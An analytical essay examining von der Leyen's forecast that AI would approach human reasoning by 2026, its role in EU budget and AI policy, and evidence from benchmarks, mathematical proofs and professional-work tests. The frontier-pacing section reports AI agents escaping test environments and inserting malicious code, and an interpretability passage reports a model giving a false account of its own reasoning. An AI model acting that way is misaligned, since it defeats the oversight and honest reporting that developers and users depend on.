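Von der Leyen appears never to have retracted or corrected the sentence. The spokesperson's remarks were the nearest thing to a correction, but in them the spokesperson denied that anything needed correcting. When von der Leyen returned to the subject in September 2026, she called for pacing the most advanced models because of their disruptive potential, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other partners.

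The Commission could easily have corrected the claim by changing "we expect" to "some expect", the wording von der Leyen had used in Paris, while keeping the whole argument for flexibility. That would have met the letter's main objection without conceding that the forecast was false, and it would have been more accurate than the spokesperson's explanation.

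## What the claim did in EU budget and AI policy

The clearest result of von der Leyen's forecast was the dispute about it. There is little sign that it changed the EU's budget or AI policy, because the main plans either predate the speech or were justified on other grounds. Her critics have a stronger case against the underlying belief that AI is quickly approaching human abilities. The Commission had put a version of that belief into an official plan six weeks before she spoke.

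| Date | What the Commission or its President did | Relation to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Von der Leyen promises a European Competitiveness Fund in her programme for a second term | Ten months earlier |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris speech, with 20 billion euros for AI "gigafactories" | Contains the "some expect" version |
| 9 April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | Mentions AGI, six weeks earlier |
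| 20 May 2025 | Budget speech | The forecast itself |
| 16 July 2025 | Budget proposal for 2028–2034 | Eight weeks later |
| 8 October 2025 | Apply AI strategy | Nearly five months later |
| 19 November 2025 | Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws | Six months later |

The items in the first three rows can't be effects of von der Leyen's May claim. Those in the last three could be, but further evidence is needed to show a link.

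### The budget proposal

In July 2025 the Commission asked for a budget of nearly 2 trillion euros. *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (Council of the EU, 2026) still gives that figure. The Commission proposed merging 52 spending programmes into 16 and keeping part of each country's money in reserve. In a severe crisis it would also be able to lend governments up to about 400 billion euros. Von der Leyen had called for this flexibility in May, but her officials are very unlikely to have designed it in the eight weeks after her speech.

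The forecast itself doesn't seem to have reached the budget documents. Shrishak and Birhane collected examples of speculation about AGI in EU policy from the Commission's AI plans and its in-house chatbot, but none from the budget proposal.

Von der Leyen has also argued for the budget since then without repeating the forecast. In August 2026, she told French business leaders that the next budget would be "the financing arm for our independence" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*, 2026). More than 450 billion euros, over a fifth of the total, would go to the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. A separate part of the speech presented AI as a way to raise productivity and as a technology for which Europe must not depend on others. In September, she told the European Parliament that "our budget is about our future" and again asked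 for new sources of revenue (*State of the Union 2026 Address*, 2026).

Von der Leyen's remarks on skills in the August speech fit especially badly with the idea that the Commission was planning around the forecast. She said that nearly two in three small and medium-sized companies couldn't find the skills they needed, and she proposed more training, better recognition of qualifications and easier movement of workers between countries. She didn't suggest that AI might soon fill some of the gaps, even though she was speaking in the year she had expected it to approach human reasoning.

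The forecast might still have helped her win over the national governments, but the negotiations offer little support for this. In October 2026 Ireland, which was chairing the talks between governments, proposed a cut of 8%, to 1.6 trillion euros, according to The Irish Times' *EU presidency proposes 8% cut to 2028-2034 EU budget to €1.6tn* (2026). (An 8% cut to 2 trillion would leave 1.84 trillion. The lower figure probably leaves out future inflation. In 2025 prices the Commission had asked for about 1.76 trillion.)

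The European Parliament's negotiators rejected the draft because it cut too much. The Brussels Times' *EU budget battle intensifies as Parliament rejects Irish Presidency draft* (2026) reported that one negotiator, Carla Tavares, pointed to a 12.8% cut in competitiveness spending. The part of the budget most likely to pay for AI would therefore be cut by a larger percentage than the budget as a whole. Competitiveness covers far more than AI, and farmers and regions have powerful defenders. But a government that expected AI to reason almost like a person within months would have had a reason to protect this money, and the draft doesn't suggest that many did.

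Siegfried Mureșan, another of the Parliament's negotiators, said that even the Commission's proposal only kept the budget at its current level. The total would rise from 1.2 trillion to nearly 2 trillion, but inflation and economic growth account for much of the increase, and some of the money would repay debt from the pandemic.

By late November, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of national leaders, had lowered the figure further in a draft compromise 10% below the Commission's proposal, with a 21% cut in spending outside the EU. The New Union Post's *Costa's 2028-2034 MFF nego box further cuts Global Europe* (2026) reported the draft before a special summit on the budget. Costa presented his plan to the public as realistic in the European Council's *A realistic proposal for the EU's next long-term budget* (2026).

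### AGI in the Commission's AI plans

Critics' best evidence is the AI Continent Action Plan's line about a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane call this "policymaking by speculation". They argue that company heads speculate about AGI, the Commission copies the speculation into its plans, and the public pays for them.

The Action Plan came out in April 2025, so von der Leyen's May sentence can't have been its source. Both probably came from a belief already circulating in the Commission when she spoke in Paris in February. This partly supports the critics, because if the Commission had already endorsed the idea in a formal plan, the claim in the budget speech was more than a speechwriter's slip. But the sentence in the plan is more careful than hers, because it gives no date and describes a move towards AGI without guaranteeing its arrival.

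It is harder to tell what the belief changed. It would most affect policy on the gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. They are a much better investment if bigger models keep becoming more capable. Von der Leyen announced 20 billion euros for them in the same Paris speech in which she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning.

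The gigafactories can also be justified without AGI. A government that expects AI to remain a very useful tool might still not want its companies to rent all their computing power from the United States. Von der Leyen made roughly this argument in August 2026, when she reported that the first call for gigafactories had drawn 77 proposals from 16 countries. The Commission may have believed in AGI first and found the argument about dependence later, but nothing public shows this.

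Shrishak and Birhane also object to the "AI first" policy in the Apply AI strategy, under which organisations should consider AI as "a potential solution" whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. They say that the Commission "imposes AI — regardless of merit". This overstates the policy, because an organisation can consider AI and reject it, and the strategy also asks it to weigh the risks. The policy is still biased towards AI, since officials don't have to consider hiring more staff or using a simpler computer program every time they make a decision. But the bias doesn't depend on AGI, since a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays only needs a system that reads X-rays well.

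Besides the 7 million euros for GPT@EC, the Commission's in-house chatbot, they give several figures for the cost of speculation:

- GPT@EC relies on existing cloud contracts, for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly 200 million euros between 2020 and 2024.
- The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.
- In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024. In the area around Dublin, where a third of the population lives, they used 48% in 2023.

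The chatbot's cost is small. The Commission employs about 32,000 people, so the chatbot costs roughly 70 euros per person per year and would pay for itself if it saved each of them a couple of hours. The cloud contracts are much larger, but they began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of the money presumably bought ordinary computing services.

The Irish figures are more worrying, although they too mostly cover data centres that companies built for other purposes before the boom in generative AI. They show how heavily data centres can load a small country's grid, and Ireland's environmental agency had already warned that the country was not on track for its 2030 emissions target. Any plan to triple Europe's capacity should address this. But to blame speculation about AGI for the added grid load and emissions, one would have to show that the EU would have wanted much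 less capacity without it. Shrishak and Birhane establish that the Commission believed in a leap towards AGI and give good reasons to doubt the evidence for it, but they don't show which decisions would have been different otherwise.

### Who supplies the knowledge

Hannah Ruschemeier, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, gives an account of hype that works without AGI. Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, describes what she calls "epistemic capture", in which companies influence lawmakers by supplying the knowledge that lawmakers use. It works roughly like this:

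1. Only a handful of companies can afford to develop the largest AI models, so they know the most about them.
2. Their research departments publish an enormous amount, including work on ethics and regulation.
3. Universities struggle to compete, and smaller companies can't afford such departments at all.
4. Lawmakers need technical expertise and get much of it from the companies they are supposed to regulate.
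5. The companies' assumptions then enter the law, above all the assumption that AI means innovation and that regulation gets in its way.

Von der Leyen's forecast fits this account quite well, though Ruschemeier doesn't discuss it. When the Commission had to give the sources for its view of AI's future, it named three company heads and one professor. The fit is imperfect because the Commission cited the executives' public remarks, while Ruschemeier is mainly concerned with scientific publications, which are harder to dismiss.

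Ruschemeier's main example is the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed nine days after the scientists published their letter. One change would add an exception to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, letting developers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to build and operate AI systems. She points out that a system for making deepfakes could in theory benefit, while a conventional program used in life-saving medical research would still need to meet strict consent rules. This is a strong example of hype in lawmaking because the exception depends on whether the technology counts as AI, not on how it is used.

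Ruschemeier's other example is weaker. The omnibus would also postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to the end of 2027, and to 2028 for some of them. Those rules rely on technical standards from private bodies, which missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. She reasonably objects that private organisations have held up a democratically adopted law. But missing standards are an ordinary reason for a delay, and companies would probably have asked for one even without the excitement about AI.

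Ruschemeier concedes that hype is not the only cause. She also mentions geopolitical tensions, shifting political majorities and economic trends.

### Competitiveness, American pressure and dependence

The most obvious rival explanation is the EU's worry about its economy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission that blamed Europe's weak productivity growth partly on its failure to keep up in digital technology. Von der Leyen still cites him as the guide for her economic policy. By August 2026 she had proposed 12 omnibus packages, which she said would save companies around 17 billion euros a year. Most of them deal with subjects other than AI, such as farming and companies' sustainability reports. The Commission is loosening rules in nearly every area, and this could explain why it is loosening AI rules too, whatever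 it believes about AI.

The United States also pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against regulating AI too heavily. That August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure may help explain why the Commission softened its digital laws when it did, but it doesn't explain the gigafactories, which are meant to make Europe less reliant on American companies.

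Concern about dependence explains these EU budget and AI policy decisions much better. In her September 2025 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen called European AI "crucial for our independence", as heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reported that by the following June, when company heads met G7 leaders in France, concern about American dominance had led to growing calls for Europe to control its own technology. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the framing had changed but that the EU had not managed to reduce its dependence in practice.

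These explanations overlap, and none accounts for every policy. But each would apply whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026, in 2050 or never, so it is very difficult to attribute any particular decision to the May forecast, even one made after it.

### The G7 lunch of June 2026

Von der Leyen met the executives again on 17 June 2026, when the G7 leaders had lunch with Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at the summit in Evian. A few days earlier the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, and Newsday reported that the ban overshadowed the discussion. Europeans lost access for more than two weeks, until 1 July, which gave them a practical example of the dependence that von der Leyen had been warning about.

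Von der Leyen responded by asking for partnership with the US. The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026) quotes her argument that the two already use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so it is in both their interests that Europeans can safely use the best models. She also credited American models with "unprecedented capabilities" and described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI, according to The National (2026). ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reported that she wrote in a post afterwards that AI was developing exponentially.

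The press reports include no evidence from her for these statements, but they were easier to defend than the one from May 2025. "Exponentially" was partly true in the literal sense, since the length of the software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling at a fairly steady rate for years. "Unprecedented capabilities" described models that already existed, so an outsider with access to them could check the claim.

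The EU had been negotiating for that access before the suspension. It wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use Anthropic's Mythos, one of the suspended models. Anthropic said the model could search large amounts of code on its own for unknown security holes and combine them into an attack. ENISA officials were due to join a meeting with the company in San Francisco the day after the lunch. This was a better way to learn about AI than quoting an executive, but the EU still needed permission from Anthropic and evidently from Washington.

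### Backing a slowdown

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said she would "invite the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models. She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

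This time she offered more than company forecasts. Soares and Jahangir report that she pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments and inserted malicious code. She also warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Incidents are better evidence than predictions because investigators can examine what happened. These incidents are a good reason to worry about how well companies control their models, but they don't by themselves show that slowing development is the right response, since stricter security might also have prevented them.

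For that step she relied on the companies, mainly on Amodei. In his essay of 12 September, the source of her phrase "pace the frontier", he had asked rival labs to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. He also wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that the labs could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day, according to Stanciuc. But on 15 September, the day before von der Leyen spoke, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly disagreed, arguing that competition already gave labs a reason to build safely.

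Von der Leyen cited the CEOs of "the most advanced companies" but didn't mention his dissent. She could reply that Meta's models were not among the most advanced. Even so, her wording again made a divided group sound united, much as the change from "some expect" to "we expect" had between February and May 2025.

The Commission may have a practical reason to talk to the labs about this. EU competition law, which the Commission enforces, prohibits agreements between companies that limit technical development, unless the benefits justify them. An agreement among labs to slow down could therefore need the Commission's approval as well as Washington's. Von der Leyen did not raise the point, at least in the passages the press quoted, but it would give the meeting something concrete to decide.

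Her new position was also hard to reconcile with the one she had taken in Paris three weeks earlier, when she said that Europe must control the main elements of AI, including "state-of-the art models". She now said, "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology", and argued that Europe could still draw the greatest value from it. In its summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promised initiatives in November for AI in sectors such as health, transport and manufacturing.

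This is a reasonable strategy if AI remains a tool that companies can buy and apply. It is much riskier if models are about to match people at most intellectual work, because whoever controls those models would have enormous power over the companies that depend on them. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself, and that Europe needs enough technical depth to keep its advantages.

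### The powers the Commission already has

Some researchers think the Commission takes advanced AI too lightly, which is nearly the opposite of Shrishak and Birhane's complaint. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed von der Leyen's direct remarks in September about the dangers. But he told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would remain under meaningful human control.

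The AI Act already allows part of what Uuk wants. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen had adopted the industry's language about slowing down while the Commission held enforcement powers over the same models.

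In her defence, those powers were six weeks old when she gave the speech, and an investigation takes longer than that. Most of the leading developers are also outside Europe, as sceptics pointed out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The Commission can set conditions for selling a model in the EU, but it has much less influence over what a company in California trains and uses internally. Voluntary discussion might influence that internal work in ways the law can't.

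It would still be odd to start with a request for cooperation and leave the legal powers unused. The Commission no longer has to take an executive's word for how capable these models are or how safely their developers handle them. Soon afterwards, on 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that incidents at AI labs had created the first test of whether the Commission would enforce its rules.

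## Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026

By early December 2026, von der Leyen's forecast had come true on the test-performance reading. AI systems had earned perfect scores on the best-known mathematics contest for school students and had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. The forecast had not come true on the human-level reading, because the best models still fell short at ordinary professional work, especially when it required judgement. On the faster-progress reading, she was clearly right about mathematics and probably right more generally. The results of 2026 can't settle whether she had good grounds for the forecast in May 2025.

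### Tests and well-defined problems

If von der Leyen's claim is read as being about test performance, high scores support it if the questions were new, since a model's training data may have included older questions and their answers. Solutions to previously unsolved problems are stronger evidence, because there was no answer to copy. The claim would be doubtful on this reading if scores fell sharply on new questions, or if skilled people still outperformed AI on most kinds of well-defined problem.

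In May 2025, the month of the budget speech, AI was only modestly useful in research mathematics. By late May a team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert in the right area might have achieved any one of these results.

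That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives school students six problems over two days and asks for full proofs. The problems require ingenuity but only fairly elementary mathematics. They are new, so contestants can't memorise the answers, but each has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

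Humanity's Last Exam tests a much wider range of subjects, from mathematics to classics. Experts wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, each with a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

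Scores did rise, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable. Fable could use tools, and the exam's makers had kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. The exam also tests knowledge as much as reasoning, and a brilliant chemist would fail most questions outside chemistry. The makers have since produced a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in independent testing by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

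OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored close to the maximum on two other tests. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out the rules of small games without instructions, so knowledge from training helps less. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. But the AI tools company MindStudio points out that Astra took the test under more favourable conditions than the older models on OpenAI's chart, and that the ARC Prize team cautioned against treating the score as proof of general intelligence.

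### The proofs of autumn 2026

The best evidence for the test-performance reading is a series of proofs that began in September 2026. The last of them would have been hard to predict in August, when Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had told an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

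The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are spread, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any point never strays far from a known estimate. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

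Then the results came quickly:

- In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for the flow of fluids can break down. It was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, that anyone had solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted. Rumours circulated about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied them.
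- On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 results, almost all from a simple prompt to a model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.
- On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, along with a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

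Local smoothing, a conjecture Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, states that a wave that focuses extremely sharply for an instant can't stay that sharp for long. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other famous questions, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a shape can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. The key was a new auxiliary equation that the models constructed, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reported that the models produced the proof on 18 October and that a version for the proof checker Lean was ready the next day.

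Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write out every step of an argument so that a computer can check it. Alpöge published the Riemann proof only in this form, as 17 million lines of code. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

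1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. The code runs. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, went through an exported copy of the proof. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false argument.

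Few human proofs have been checked this much. OpenAI's 6 October release is less secure as a whole, because only some of its results had Lean versions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results compiled the next day, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those without Lean versions "could have issues".

Claude found the Riemann proof with Alpöge, who had worked with it for months. By his own account, he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe". For example, Claude suggested repeating a step about √X times when counting primes up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. These passages appear in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The most famous result is therefore evidence of what a strong mathematician can do with AI, while the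 October results are better evidence of what AI can do with little help.

On the test-performance reading, however, AI only has to match skilled people, so it doesn't need to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Very few skilled mathematicians ever prove anything on the scale of local smoothing. AI meets this standard less fully outside mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. A skilled person might also fail some of these tasks, but people can still compete with a system that fails more than a quarter of them.

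### Ordinary professional work

If von der Leyen's claim is read as meaning human-level reasoning, the best evidence for it would be AI that did most kinds of intellectual work about as well as competent people, with no more supervision than they need. That work includes deciding what matters, noticing a misunderstood instruction and recognising poor work, even one's own. "Approach" leaves room for some gaps, so a few odd weaknesses would not refute the claim, but a weakness in judgement that affected most professional work would.

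In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

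An average of 82% could be called close. Epoch AI is a demanding employer, and many competent professionals would also fail to meet its standard. It is one organisation grading its own kind of work, and a law firm or a hospital might have got quite different results.

The way the models fell short is more damaging than their scores. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A manager can quickly fix a junior analyst's report that is 82% right if the analyst knows which parts may be wrong, but has to check everything if the analyst thinks it is better than a colleague's stronger report.

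*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests judgement more directly. The researchers showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

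Random guessing on 92 pairs would get 46 right on average, give or take about 5. The best model's 60% is about 55 pairs, only just better than luck would explain, and a score slightly below chance may be bad luck. So the test can't show that newer models have become worse, but it does show fairly clearly that none of them came near the human estimate, equivalent to about 71 pairs. The experts' labels are also opinions about which research is promising, and they may sometimes be wrong.

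Physical tasks count for less in judging von der Leyen's claim, because few people in her audience would have thought of robots when she said "reasoning". In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A person would presumably find everyday movement much easier, and human reasoning does include working out how to move an object from one place to another, but 61% is rather impressive for models that mainly process text.

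Some people at OpenAI think AI has passed the threshold. According to the newsletter Latent Space, "Greg", evidently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here when GPT-6 Astra came out. After using the model heavily, Latent Space also came to consider it a fully capable AI engineer. The case for human-level AI is strongest in software, and someone whose work is mostly programming could reasonably believe that AI has approached human reasoning.

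Still, if von der Leyen's claim is read as meaning human-level reasoning, it covers reasoning in general, and the evidence is against it. A model released in the last weeks of December could change this, but it would have to be much better at the kind of judgement where the latest models have made little visible progress. Von der Leyen never said how close to human reasoning AI had to come, so someone who sets a lower bar than Epoch AI's could reasonably disagree.

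### How a system can prove theorems and fail at reports

The ability to prove great theorems turned out to be a poor guide to what else an AI could do. Before 2026, many people assumed that any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do almost everything else. Such an AI was "not one I'd want to meet", the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, and if it came, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of anyone's problems. The assumption would be sensible about a person, since someone who can prove a great theorem can nearly always write a decent report as well. AI differed from people in this respect for at least three reasons.

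First, a computer can check a proof. Developers train reasoning models by letting them try problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, and they can do this millions of times when a computer can check the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that these methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". No program can check whether a research proposal is promising or whether a report has picked out the right findings, so there is much less to train on.

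Second, a model needs to find a proof only once. If it has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%, and the checker rejects the failed attempts. By contrast, if a piece of office work has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if nobody catches the mistakes. Making many attempts doesn't help much if the model can't tell which one is best.

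The third reason is that the statement of a theorem fully specifies the task. In ordinary work, much of the task is finding out what the client needs, which facts are missing and when to stop. Alpöge did much of this for Claude when he chose the direction.

The Riemann proof itself illustrates the gap. Alpöge also tried to get Claude to write the argument out for human readers, and the attempts came to over 250,000 pages, so he published only the code. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as quoted in McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*. Explaining a result to colleagues is an ordinary part of a mathematician's job, and Claude couldn't yet do it for its own proof. (In fairness, no human has managed it either, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler soon.)

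### Compared with the older forecasts

The faster-progress reading is the easiest to test. It gains support whenever AI reaches a milestone before the date forecasters gave, and loses support when AI is late or only on time. The forecast has to be for the same milestone, because a forecast date for "human-level AI" can't be fairly compared with the date AI proved a theorem.

Several such forecasts concern mathematics. In July 2025, two months after the speech, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was July 2036 for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem on its own and publishing the solution in a journal. A prediction market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, forecast 2034. The table compares these and other forecasts with what happened.

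| Milestone | Forecast date | Who forecast it, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | AI researchers, 2023 | September 2026 |
| AI proves theorems fit for the top journals | 2045 | AI researchers, 2023 | 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem on its own | July 2036 | Metaculus, July 2025 | Arguably September 2026, if a journal publishes the proof |
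| AI solves a Millennium problem | March 2034 | Prediction market, July 2025 | September 2026 |
| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s | Metaculus, July 2026 | November 2026 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 | Not yet |

The first row happens to contain both of von der Leyen's dates, with 2050 as the year of even odds and 2026 as the outcome. If she had said "we thought AI would only solve the great problems of mathematics around 2050, and now we expect this to happen already next year", she would have been exactly right. Nothing indicates that she meant anything so specific, and hardly anyone would have believed her if she had said it.

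These forecasts have weaknesses. Only 16 people had contributed to the Metaculus median of 2036. Many forecasters also leave their predictions unchanged for months, so Mowshowitz thinks the group's real expectation for the Riemann hypothesis was somewhat earlier than the 2035 shown just before the proof, though nowhere near 2026. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. The same Metaculus forecasters gave a 28% chance of success before 2030, and as of November 2025 a larger group of 230 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, in isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The early proof surprised people, but many had considered it possible.

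Mathematics is also the most favourable subject for this comparison, but progress in software was faster than expected too. Extending METR's March 2025 trend to December 2026 gives a time horizon of about 80 minutes at 80% reliability, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached more than twice that in May. But there is no evidence yet that the researchers' date in the last row of the table was too late, and the experts the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 still placed AGI around the middle of the century. The spokesperson's claim about faster progress was therefore correct for the things AI does best, which is probably enough to make it correct overall.

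### Do correct answers show reasoning?

Some scientists would say that AI can pass any number of tests without reasoning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson alluded to it in the title of his post of 20 November 2026, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", which is listed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

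The best-known experiment on the sceptics' side is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models succeeded up to a certain number of discs and then failed completely, even when the researchers gave them the method, which someone who understood it could have kept using.

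Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models had reached their output limits. Solving a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote it correctly. He also found that some versions of another puzzle in the study had no solution. These objections refute a large part of the result, but not all, because Shojaee and colleagues had also seen models cut their reasoning short well before the limit.

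Other researchers have studied a model's internal workings instead of its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This showed that it had gone through an intermediate step. But a model that reasons can still give a false account of its reasoning. When they asked it how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method that children learn at school, although internally it had used a quite different one.

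All these experiments used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The Riemann proof makes it very hard to maintain that AI only repeats what it has read, because no text contained the proof and each of its steps follows from earlier ones. Finding such a proof takes reasoning if mathematicians' work does.

A better question is whether it is *human* reasoning. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, whose impossibility argument lay behind part of the scientists' letter, object to inferring human-like thought from human-like output, and 17 million lines of code don't refute that objection. The distinction also matters in practice. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks that AI has now overtaken people in arguably their most difficult mental endeavour. But difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. A few years ago, as djbinder (2026) recalls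 in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, AI couldn't reliably multiply numbers. If AI reasons differently from people, success at the hardest human tasks doesn't guarantee success at easier ones, so researchers have to test those separately, as Epoch AI did.

### A correct forecast and a justified one

A forecast is correct if the event happens, and justified if the forecaster had good enough evidence at the time for the confidence they expressed. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other.

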